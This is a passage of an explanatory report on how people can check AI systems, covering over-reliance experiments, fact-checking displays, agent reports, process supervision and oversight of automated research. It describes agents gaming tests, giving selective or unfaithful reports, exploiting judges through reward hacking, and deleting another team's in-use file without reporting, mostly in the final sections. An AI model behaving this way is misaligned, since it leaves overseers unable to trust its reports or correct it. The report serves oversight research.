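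Adding notes to a prediction made no significant difference. Notes alone moved people's judgements in the same directions as predictions, but less, so they did less harm and less good, much like the flags on the crisis calls. The notes pointed to data that participants could read for themselves, yet they had less influence than an uncheckable percentage shown in a solid red bar.

### What the results have in common

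It is more useful to sort these experiments by when people saw the AI's judgement and what they could have checked it against than to count how many found that people decided better with information and how many with advice. The experiments differ in too many ways for a count to mean much.

| Decision | When people saw the AI's judgement | What they could check it against | What happened when it was wrong |
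|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis calls (clinicians and non-experts) | With the case | The call summary | Biased recommendations swayed them, biased flags did not |
| Trauma care (clinicians) | After most first answers | The spoken report | They gave up 2 of 31 right answers |
| Ingredients (non-experts) | At once | The photograph | 8% chose correctly, against 49% without AI |
| Ingredients (non-experts) | After a delay | The photograph | 27% chose correctly |
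| Diversions (pilots) | When the airport closed | A call to air traffic control | 6 of 8 overlooked the traffic, against 1 of 8 without AI |
| Intensive care (mostly nursing students) | With the case | Vital signs and test results | Judgement 96% to 120% worse |

Of the possible explanations, the timing of the recommendation best fits the results. Wrong recommendations did the most harm when people saw them before forming their own view. But only the experiments on meals and apartments deliberately varied the timing, and both tested non-experts on low-stakes questions. The trauma clinicians were experts, but they chose when to answer.

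Expertise gave little protection. Biased recommendations swayed clinicians about as much as non-experts, and professional pilots overlooked a problem that pilots in an earlier focus group had raised unprompted. The Ohio State researchers say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. The trauma clinicians may be an exception, but the advice reached them late, which could explain their results just as well.

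People can over-rely on advice even without time pressure, as the pilots who followed the system to Hanover did. Time pressure matters more for the remedy, because a pilot who has to react to ice on the tail close to the ground can't settle on an answer before looking at the display. Mastrianni and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which non-experts under time pressure answered faster, and with similar accuracy, when advice came first. The experience of the pilots who planned ahead with hints suggests that when an emergency is foreseeable, people can do some of their independent thinking before it starts.

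Checkability is the hardest factor to judge. In every row of the table, people had something to check the AI against, but this often failed to protect them, perhaps because they had to work out where to look. The red message about the three bathrooms directed people to the relevant fact, and it helped. But none of these experiments showed people a false measurement on its own. They mostly compared sometimes-wrong advice with accurate information, which gives information an unfair advantage. The trauma clinicians often worried about relying too much on recommendations, but few had concerns about the information display, which one surgical resident expected to be "pretty objective". If that attitude is common, clinicians might scrutinize a false blood pressure reading less than a false recommendation.

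## Does evidence without a verdict help people check a language model?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes make false statements that sound plausible. A second AI can help a person catch them, either by recommending a verdict of true or false or by quoting passages that bear on the statement. The quoted passages are measurements, and they are unusually easy to check because the reader can open the source and see whether the words are there.

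### Passages or explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared evidence alone with a model's explained verdict in a study of 80 people, split into five groups. Each person judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. One true claim, for example, was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. One group saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant. Another saw ChatGPT's explanation, based on the same paragraphs, of why the claim was true or false.

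| What people saw | All claims correct | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Passages and explanations seem to help people check claims about equally well overall, and people took 1.01 minutes per claim with explanations, compared with 2.53 with passages. But people who read a wrong explanation usually believed it. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so people who read its explanations would have done slightly better by accepting every verdict.

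The passages gave only modest protection against ChatGPT's errors. On the claims ChatGPT got wrong, people who read the passages scored 54%, little better than chance. For 18.5% of all the claims, the passages lacked some of the sentences needed to judge them, and ChatGPT had worked from the same passages. Those may well be the claims it got wrong, in which case ChatGPT's readers and the people who read the passages lacked the same evidence.

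Si and colleagues also showed people ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim, or the passages together with the explanation. Both approaches reduced over-reliance, but neither made people more accurate than the passages alone did.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a similar pattern among people who checked an AI's answers against a document. People were faster with selected passages or written explanations than with the whole document, but the explanations made them worse at spotting wrong answers. The paper recommends passages for simple checks and suggests that the whole document may lead to higher accuracy on complicated ones.

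### Taking the verdict away

ChatGPT's explanations contained both a verdict and reasoning, so Si and colleagues could not tell which had misled people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a much larger study at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from answers Google's chatbot had given real users, and trained raters established which were accurate.

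The researchers then built an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains what they imply about each claim, and gives a verdict on each claim and on the sentence. A program rejects any output whose quotations don't match the search results word for word. The fact-checker runs 50 times on every sentence. Its answer is the most common verdict, and its confidence is the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

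Because the output comes in separate parts, the researchers could show some parts and hide others. They recruited ten groups of about 72 people each, all of whom could search the web. One group had no help. Others saw the search results alone, the search results with selected quotations, or various combinations of quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The main analysis covered the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI judged 60.5% of these correctly.

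| What raters saw | All 280 correct | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The last figure follows from the others in its row. The paper also gives the unaided accuracy as 69.3% in one place, but only 67.3% fits the breakdown, so the gain from evidence was about six percentage points rather than four.)

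Only the group with search results and quotations did significantly better than the unaided raters. This evidence helped them when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. Reasoning and verdicts helped raters even more when the AI was right, but hurt them so much when it was wrong that most of the benefit disappeared.

Quotations can reveal conflicting evidence that a model's reasoning leaves out. In one sample output, the fact-checker assessed whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. In its reasoning, it cited 58.8 mg per 100 g and a daily need of 40 mg, and concluded that the sentence was accurate. It left out the range of 5 to 50 mg per 100 g given in one of its own quotations. A rater who sees only the quotations has to compare the figures and may notice the conflict, while one who has already read the conclusion has less reason to look.

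Verdicts seem to mislead people most when shown with supporting information. Verdicts shown with a confidence score, or with quotations and reasoning, made raters significantly worse on the sentences the AI got wrong. Verdicts shown alone did not make them significantly worse, although the groups may have been too small to detect the harm. Showing quotations beside the reasoning evidently wasn't enough to protect people from a wrong verdict.

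Paying raters more for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. The researchers offered some raters double pay if they got at least 80% right. Among unaided raters, this raised accuracy from about 61% to 67% on the sentences that the AI got wrong. But raters who had the same offer and saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on these sentences than the unaided raters. A bonus did reduce over-reliance in the maze experiments, but errors there were easy to confirm. Here, a rater who doubted a verdict still had to work out what the sources implied.

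The tenth group saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. Their accuracy was 64.9%, not significantly different from accuracy without help. They didn't over-rely on the AI, but they may have ignored it, since they had twice as much text to read as any other group. The researchers also hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides.

Jain and colleagues point out a limit to the good result for evidence. They sorted the sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, but a wrong verdict can rest on correct evidence. If the AI finds accurate figures for strawberries and draws the wrong conclusion, a rater who sees only the figures receives good information, yet the experiment still counts the case as an AI error. The 64.0% result therefore shows that quotations protect people from a bad inference. It doesn't show what happens when quotations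 mislead despite matching their source word for word, for instance because the AI chose an unreliable website or left out the passage that contradicts the others.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

On all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual unaided raters 75.1%. Having people check and decide everything would therefore have made the results worse. The researchers instead accepted the AI's verdict if its confidence was above 62%, and otherwise asked people and took the majority answer.

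On the 280 doubtful sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. Replacing the AI's judgments with the raters' on these sentences corrects about 30 more of them and raises overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. When raters had search results and quotations, their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time, or on about 67 more sentences than the AI, which raises overall accuracy to 91.3%.

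Part of that gain came from pooling several people's answers. Individual raters with evidence were right about 75.1% of the time on the doubtful sentences. With one such rater per sentence, overall accuracy would have been about 89.8%. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which tends to inflate the result.

A bigger problem is that the 89.3% and the 91.3% came from different rounds of the study. The unaided raters worked in the first round, while many of those with evidence had taken part before. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have helped. In a final round, they tested raters with and without evidence at the same time, and both groups could include repeat participants. Routing still beat the AI alone, but the rule scored almost the same with evidence (90.5%) as without it (90.3%).

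The same round shows why, since individual unaided raters now got 74.1% of the doubtful sentences right, up from 67.3%, and evidence no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw everything, including reasoning, verdicts and confidence, got only 70.0% right, significantly fewer than those with no help. People may have learned to find good sources themselves, so the AI's quotations would add little. Weaker raters may also have dropped out between rounds. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people without passages had only the claim, which would explain why passages helped them more.

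Routing achieved much less in Xu, Dahmani and colleagues' *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which tested it with over 420 participants and GPT-5-mini on reading comprehension, science, logic puzzles, factual questions and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3%, or about four more correct answers out of 952, which could easily be chance.

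The two studies agree better than these totals suggest. On factual questions that required a web search, Xu and colleagues' routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%. Jain and colleagues found the same gain of 1.6 percentage points with unaided raters, although in Xu and colleagues' study it amounts to only three questions. The results differ mostly on the other tasks. Routing helps only if people beat the AI on some group of cases and a signal identifies those cases. In Xu and colleagues' test as a whole, people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing would have reached only about 78% accuracy.

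The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions people should decide. On the questions where it was least sure, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and the majority answer of unaided people was right 35.2% of the time, so there was no reason to prefer the people's answers. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If the AI handed over only the cases it was unsure about, people would not see its confident errors, which are the cases they most need to check.

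The type of problem might be a better guide to whether a person or the AI should check a case. In one set of conversations, people tended to catch social manipulation, such as a chatbot steering the user towards giving out a researcher's email address, while the AI tended to catch technical threats, such as suspicious links. Xu and colleagues suggest assigning cases on this basis, but they did not test it.

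### How often does the AI have to be right?

Whether evidence alone is the better display depends on how often the AI is right about the cases that people see. Let q be that share. If raters kept behaving as they did in Jain and colleagues' ten-group experiment, their accuracy would be:

quotations only: 79.3% × q + 64% × (1 − q)

quotations, reasoning and verdicts: 86% × q + 45% × (1 − q)

Raters do equally well with and without the verdicts when q is about 74%. They do better with verdicts above that threshold and without them below it, which is why evidence alone worked better on sentences where the AI was right only 60.5% of the time. The same calculation with Si and colleagues' passages and explanations gives a threshold of about 70%. The experiments with house prices and meals in earlier sections gave similar thresholds of 76% and 80%.

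On these figures, showing a person the AI's verdict is the most accurate option only when q is between about 74% and 76%. Above that range, the AI's verdict alone is more accurate than a rater with either display. Si and colleagues' figures give a similarly narrow range, from about 70% to 73%.

The calculation assumes one rater per case, although several raters can correct one another's mistakes by majority vote. It also treats all errors as equally bad. An institution may want a person to check an accurate AI because some errors are much worse than others, or because the AI might fail in a way that its past accuracy doesn't predict. The share of errors the person catches then matters more than average accuracy, and the verdict display did badly on that measure.

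### Evidence one click away

People benefit from evidence only if they read it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which between 10% and 28% of people clicked on the links that an AI supplied. Warren and colleagues instead put the evidence in the same window, as two short documents that were one click away. They showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict and how certain the AI was. Some people also saw an explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the rest saw neither.

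About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and three never opened any. Of those who saw no explanation, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw explanations. People given an explanation may therefore skip some of the reading that could expose its mistakes.

The participants decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. They used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. This seems to contradict Si and colleagues, who found that explanations misled people badly, but everyone in the newer experiment saw the verdict and could open the evidence, and the researchers had edited the explanations to refer to specific passages. Because no group lacked the verdict or the evidence, we can't tell from this study how much harm the verdict did or how much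 the evidence prevented.

It also leaves a conflict with Jain and colleagues, whose raters followed wrong verdicts even with quotations on the screen. This may be because the studies asked different questions. Someone who felt uneasy but hadn't found the error could safely answer "do more research", whereas Jain and colleagues' raters had to say whether the sentence was accurate.

Warren and colleagues first planned to ask people whether each claim was true. In trial sessions, people concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit. Only three people tried the first version, but their behaviour suggests that the wording of a task can determine whether people check if a claim is true or check the AI.

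People can read the evidence and still judge it poorly. The researchers had removed the sources' names, and some participants took statistics in a document as a sign that it came from a respectable source. Warren and colleagues warn that a system could mislead people by quoting genuine evidence selectively, especially from documents too long to read in full.

The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) reprints this study, so it isn't independent confirmation. It does add a test of whether highlighted text is what the model used. Suppose a model would answer "Havana" from memory but is given a document that says "Accra". If it answers "Accra", the answer must have come from the document, and a good highlighting method should mark that word. Several widely used methods often failed to mark it, and the position of the text and the length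 of the document affected every method tested.

A highlighted passage can be genuine and relevant even if the model did not base its verdict on it, just as heart-scan software can display an outline that it does not use. This hardly matters to a person who only wants to know whether a claim is true.

Sun also compared two ways of generating explanations of an AI's uncertainty. One more faithfully reflected what had made the model uncertain, but people rated its explanations as less helpful. User ratings are therefore a poor way to choose between explanations.

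### Splitting the question into parts

Many claims combine several facts. One claim in He, Hemmer and colleagues' *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) is true only if the General Agreement on Trade in Services is a treaty, its purpose was to extend the trading system to services, and every member of the World Trade Organization has joined it. In their experiment with 233 people, some participants worked through such parts one by one, with the documents the AI had retrieved for each, before deciding about the whole claim.

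Overall, people were no more accurate this way than when they judged the claim in one step. It helped when the AI's advice was misleading, especially if people paid close attention to the parts, but it could also make them reject good advice. The researchers then asked some participants to consider how useful each document was, hoping to make them more careful. These participants did worse, probably because the task had become too demanding.

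Xu and colleagues had one group of people help answer some of the subtasks within a question. GPT-5-mini divided each question into subtasks, answered them, and referred those where its confidence was below 80% to a person. It then combined all the answers into a final one. Another group saw the model's two most likely answers to the whole question, each with a short explanation. The comparison used 122 questions on which the model was unsure.

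| Method | All correct | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without help | 28.4% | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People who saw two AI answers | 38.3% | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Delegated subtasks | 26.3% | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing two answers helped significantly only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. It was milder than what Jain and colleagues found, since people did no worse on these questions than they did without help. The second suggestion was sometimes correct, but people tended to favour the first.

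Delegation showed no such imbalance, but it also produced no overall benefit. The researchers attribute the lack of over-reliance to people answering the subtasks without seeing the model's answers, but elsewhere their paper describes a screen that displayed those answers. The model, not the person, also gave the final answer, so the percentages measure the whole procedure rather than anyone's judgement.

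The average combines very different results across tasks. On factual questions that required several searches, the majority answer was right for 11 of 20 questions with delegation, compared with nine for unaided people and six for the AI. Each search was a separate question that a person could answer and check. On graduate-level science questions, one of 12 answers was right with delegation, compared with six for unaided people. These questions often required putting several facts together. In some cases, the model answered every subtask with high confidence, without asking anyone for help, and was wrong.

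The worst results came from the 17 conversations in which an AI might have been deceiving someone. Unaided people judged nine of them correctly, while delegation produced no correct judgments. In one conversation, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click on a malicious link while discussing gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, and none of them involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

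## What could a general agent report that a person can check?

Heart-scan software measures the same few things for every patient, and a doctor normally sees the measurements before anyone acts on them. For a general agent that does a day's office work, nobody has fixed in advance which quantities it should report. The work can take hundreds of steps, and the agent may have sent emails, changed records or moved money before anyone looks. Much of its report also describes its own actions rather than something external, like a patient's heart.

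### Paying the invoices

Suppose a company tells an agent to reconcile its ledger with the bank's records and then pay the invoices due. The bank account holds €84,200 in the morning. By evening the agent has paid 40 invoices and reports "all paid correctly". The finance manager can either accept this report or redo the day's work.

The agent could instead report that it made 40 payments, that they came to €61,350, and that the balance should now be €22,850. The manager can compare these figures with the bank's statement in a minute, and the check would take no longer for 400 invoices. The comparison has to be with the bank's statement because the agent wrote the day's entries in the ledger, so a match there would show only that the agent was consistent.

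Matching totals don't show who received the money, so the agent could also list the records it changed, attach the supporting document for each payment, and name the permissions it used, such as access to the bank account.

| What the agent reports | What the manager can compare it with | An error that would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Totals and balance | The bank's own statement | The right amount, paid to the wrong supplier |
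| Changed records | That morning's copy of the ledger | A record that needed correcting and that the agent left alone |
| The invoice behind each payment | The order and the delivery note | A genuine order, but an invoice with a fraudster's bank details |
| Permissions used | Access logs that the agent can't edit | A wrong payment within the agent's spending limit |

Some errors could pass all of these checks. Say a supplier sends an invoice for €1,800 and, a week later, a reminder with a new reference number, and the agent pays both. The totals match, the ledger shows both payments, each payment has a document, and the agent had permission to make both. The manager will find the mistake only by noticing that the two documents refer to the same delivery. Checking all 40 invoices for this would take two hours at three minutes each. If the manager checks ten at random, there is a 25% chance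 that the second payment is among them.

A simple program could check in seconds for two payments against one delivery, and the check would be independent as long as the agent neither wrote nor ran the program. An invoice the agent never found is harder to catch because it appears nowhere in the report. To catch one, the company needs a list of its debts from another source, such as its suppliers' statements.

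A doctor can redraw a bad outline, but the company may not be able to recover a wrong payment, so the agent should prepare the payments and wait for the manager to release them. The company can also decide in advance what the agent should report, because it pays invoices every month. But if it asked an agent to find out why profits had fallen, the agent would have to choose what to report.

### Judging the steps

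"All paid correctly" can also be true by luck. If the agent couldn't read the bank details on an invoice and used last year's, the money may still arrive, but doing the same thing again could send the next payment to a closed account. A person might catch this by checking the agent's steps, but not by checking only the result. In AI research, process supervision means judging or rewarding a system's steps, and outcome supervision means judging only its final result.

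In 2022 Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, argued for process supervision because some tasks, such as forecasting decades ahead, have no results to train on. They also argued that where results exist, a system may learn to make them look good by any means, including tampering with whatever measures them. They compared their approach to engineering, where people expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

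They also saw an obstacle, which is that developers can almost always improve a system's score by training all its parts together for the final result, and the parts then lose their separate meanings. Jointly trained concept bottleneck models have the same problem when hidden information leaks into their named features.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained one language model to reach correct answers to school maths problems and another to imitate solutions written by people. When a further model chose among 96 attempts at each problem, the two got 16.6% and 14.8% of final answers wrong, so someone who checked only the answers would hardly have noticed a difference. But among the solutions with a correct answer, 12.4% of those from the answer-trained model contained a wrong step, compared with 4.4% of those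 from the model that imitated people.

Even for school maths, the people who rated the steps often disagreed. The 12.4% is an average. It would be 2.1% if both raters had to find a step wrong, and 22.8% if one was enough.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more feedback. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as right, wrong or unclear, and the researchers trained a model to predict these labels. The model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is right. When it picked the highest-scoring of many attempts at each test problem, its pick was correct 78.2% of the time. On recent school exams and maths competitions it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a model that had learned only whether final answers were right. The two models had trained on different solutions, but training on step labels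 also did better in a smaller experiment that removed this difference.

The multiplication also shows why long tasks are difficult. If each step has a 98% chance of being right, a ten-step solution has an 82% chance of containing no error, and a hundred-step solution has a 13% chance. (An agent can sometimes notice a wrong step and undo it, so its work may still turn out well.)

Process supervision has since proved difficult to use for training. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 tried rewarding individual steps. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), they gave up because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether a step was right, and because the model would learn to exploit any model that judged it. Instead, they used fixed rules to reward correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the model could exploit a different judge, which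 scored helpfulness, by giving responses that earned high scores but that people would not have preferred. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models that judge steps can be exploited in the same way.

One response is to have an ordinary program check the steps. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the program tests whether each step fits a declared format. This could catch a date where an amount belongs, but probably not a wrong amount. Other researchers are extending trained judges beyond maths. *PRO-Step* (2026) checks both the logic of a step and whether the retrieved documents support it, and *BioPRM* (2026) looks for errors in the steps of biological protocols.

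Agents are even harder to check, because a single action is often neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that researchers therefore estimate an action's value from how the task turns out. Luck then becomes a problem again, because a bad action can still turn out well. For example, using last year's bank details for a payment would look like a good action in every month when the money arrived.

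### Approving a plan before it runs

The experiments on process supervision tested whether judging steps makes an AI more accurate, not whether people can find an agent's wrong steps. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can catch errors before the agent has done anything, when errors are easiest to fix. An agent based on GPT-3.5 planned and carried out six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, for 248 people. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. Three of the six plans had flaws.

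In the task closest to the accounts example, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan put both transactions into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it dropped a transaction, and the task failed every time unless someone edited the plan. A tutorial had explained this rule, but only 11% to 20% of the people who could not edit the plan said they distrusted it.

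For the three flawed plans, people's trust matched the plan's quality in 3% to 27% of cases, depending on the plan and the group. For the three sound plans, it matched in 75% to 97%. People evidently trusted most of the plans they saw. But the low figures make the problem look worse than it is, because He and colleagues counted trust as mistaken whenever a plan was less than perfect. When the agent worked alone, the imperfect plan for the credit card bill led to the right result 78% of the time, so trusting it was reasonable.

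Letting people edit the agent's plans did as much harm as good. It raised the success rate for the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but it worsened all three plans that were already sound. On a five-point scale, average quality was 3.8 for the agent's own plans and 3.6 to 3.7 for plans that people could edit.

The agent could also carry out a good plan badly. For a trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't fit the request. It succeeded 3% to 6% of the time when nobody supervised its actions, and 22% to 23% when people approved each one. Across all tasks, even top-rated plans led to the right result only about two thirds of the time. The agent was GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than current agents, so these success rates are out of date, but people may be just as ready to trust a plausible plan from a better agent.

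Approving the plan "pay all invoices due this month" is a weak safeguard for the finance manager, because the plan doesn't show which bank details the agent will use. A list of payments ready for release is more useful because it includes the amounts and account numbers.

### Reading the record afterwards

Agents often keep a trace, a log of their actions and reasoning. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how well people can check a computer-using agent by reading its trace. When the trace was the usual long list of steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With this display, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

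People may also check for the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way that didn't show. They were often highly confident while missing the hidden defects. They ran generic checks that could not have exposed these defects, and sometimes misread evidence that did. A finance manager would make a similar mistake by confirming that the payment file opens and has 40 lines instead of searching for two payments against one delivery.

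A second program could label traces to save people from reading them, but the labels may be wrong too. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) tested agents on maths problems with a calculator that was occasionally rigged to return wrong results. Getting the right answer, visibly rechecking the calculator and keeping the fault from spreading through the work often didn't go together. Human reviewers found the labels for rechecking the least reliable, with an agreement score of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper recommends reporting each label with its evidence. Likewise, an agent's note that it has "verified" 40 invoices is of little use unless the agent shows what it compared them with.

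Software development already has a good list of changed records. A pull request shows every line that a programmer or agent proposes to change, and it waits for approval. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular software projects. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review. Among the 12,975 that did, AI agents were the only reviewers of 58.8%, people were the only reviewers of 10.1%, and both reviewed the remaining 31.1%. (The paper gives this last share as 40.34%, which doesn't match its own counts.) So people left a recorded review on about 16% of all the pull requests. They may have looked at others without commenting, and some changes may have been too trivial to need a comment.

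A recorded human review is not always an independent check either. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes earlier research that found people are often steering the agent rather than reviewing its code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on code written by people.

Companies can keep checking manageable by letting agents do only a little at a time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%, presumably because the second gave better signals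 about which work to check. A company that compared the two on accuracy alone would miss this difference.

Longer runs contain more errors for a reviewer to find. *When to Intervene?* (2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 traces of agents that browsed the web and edited documents. If those traces are typical, a reviewer should expect an average of about one error per trace.

### Work without a bank statement

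The finance manager can rely on the bank's figures because the agent doesn't produce them. AI research can sometimes work the same way. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small AI models out of ten bad tendencies, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results. An AI monitor compared the paper with the agent's code, and a separate program then scored the trained model on test questions the agent never saw, so the researchers didn't need the agent's opinion of its own method.

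The agents found methods that reduced all ten problems, and the improvements carried over to new tests and larger models. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

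A problem still got past the measurements. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's other abilities. All ten winning methods passed, although the ability to follow instructions fell with every one of them, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The test used only 200 prompts, so it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops might have been chance. But if rises and falls were equally likely and the tests were independent, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. The tests were not fully independent, because they used the same prompts. As with the invoice that the agent paid twice, the problem shows up only when someone looks at several acceptable results together.

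Much of research has no such test. No score can show whether a study is worth doing before anyone has done it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate AI-written research proposals, then tested whether AI models preferred the same ones. On 92 pairs of proposals, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points either way. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other human researchers would agree with them 77% of the time.

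That 77% applies only to clear-cut cases. The 92 pairs come from judgements that researchers made with strong confidence after discussing the proposals with a colleague, and the two scores in each pair differed by at least two points out of five. Before the discussions, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. They may have had too little time, since a commenter on the *TASTE* announcement worked out that they spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal. Even where researchers agreed, they may not have been right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see whether the preferred ones led to better research.

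An agent that recommends a proposal could also report things a person can check, such as what the project would cost, which earlier papers tried something similar and what result would count as failure. The overseer would then have to decide how much each one matters without a tested formula. Splitting the question up further may not help, as Xu and colleagues found with conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone.

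The amount of work an agent produces can make it harder to check. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes research projects that agents carried out at Arcadia Impact, each of which produced a couple of hundred pull requests full of jargon. Researchers who read them often misunderstood what had happened. The scores that the agents were trying to raise also often didn't reflect the purpose of the task.

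*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that research of this kind could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. One reason is that the agents share training data and methods, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If they all rest on the same wrong assumption, that chance could be close to 20%, and a reviewer could check every number in every study without finding a mistake.

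## What if the agent's own reports cannot be trusted?

Unlike a heart scanner, an agent often chooses what to report and may have been rewarded in training for reports that people or programs accepted. An overseer therefore has to ask how an agent's figures came about as well as whether they are right.

### Four ways a report can mislead

Suppose an agent repairs a program and reports that 198 of its 200 tests now pass. The agent may have misread the log, and only 189 tests passed. Anyone who runs the tests again will find that error.

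The report may also be true but selective. Perhaps 198 tests do pass, but the repair made the program ten times slower, which no test measures and the agent doesn't mention. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a safety test in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. If it had filed one, it could have accurately stated how much space it freed without mentioning that the file was in use.

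Or the agent may have gamed the figure, meaning it produced the figure to satisfy the checker. It could write code that gives the right output for the 200 tests but for few other inputs. The count of 198 would again be correct, but no longer evidence that the program works.

Finally, an explanation can be unfaithful, meaning unrelated to what drove the agent's behaviour. An agent might say it rewrote a function because the function was faulty. The function may have been faulty even if the agent chose it for another reason. The difference matters when someone uses the explanation to predict what the agent will do next time.

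The medical and forensic evidence is mostly about mistakes, such as misplaced outlines, wrong doses and wrong categories. Some of it bears on selection, such as the DNA threshold that an analyst could choose after seeing the results. Leakage in concept bottleneck models is a form of unfaithfulness. But no machine in those studies adapted its output to the person checking it. A cardiologist who notices that the software draws outlines too wide can look for the same fault next week. An agent that has learned to avoid whatever a check catches will leave only the errors that the check misses. In the cost model, d is then close to zero, even if it was high for ordinary mistakes.

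### How training spoils a measure

Developers often train a model by having it attempt a task many times, then adjusting it to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. This goes wrong when the measure of success is easier to satisfy than the goal.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly training can increase the use of a shortcut. Suppose honest attempts solve a task, and so pass its tests, 40% of the time, while a shortcut passes 90% of the time but never solves the task. The model starts by using the shortcut in 10% of its attempts. Each round of training raises that share to the shortcut's share of the passing attempts in that round.

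| Training | Attempts that use the shortcut | Attempts that pass | Attempts that solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 45% | 36% |
| After one round | 20% | 50% | 32% |
| After two rounds | 36% | 58% | 26% |
| After three rounds | 56% | 68% | 18% |

Anyone who watched only the pass rate would see steady progress, even though the share of tasks solved fell by half. The share of passes that were genuine fell from 80% at the start to 26% after three rounds.

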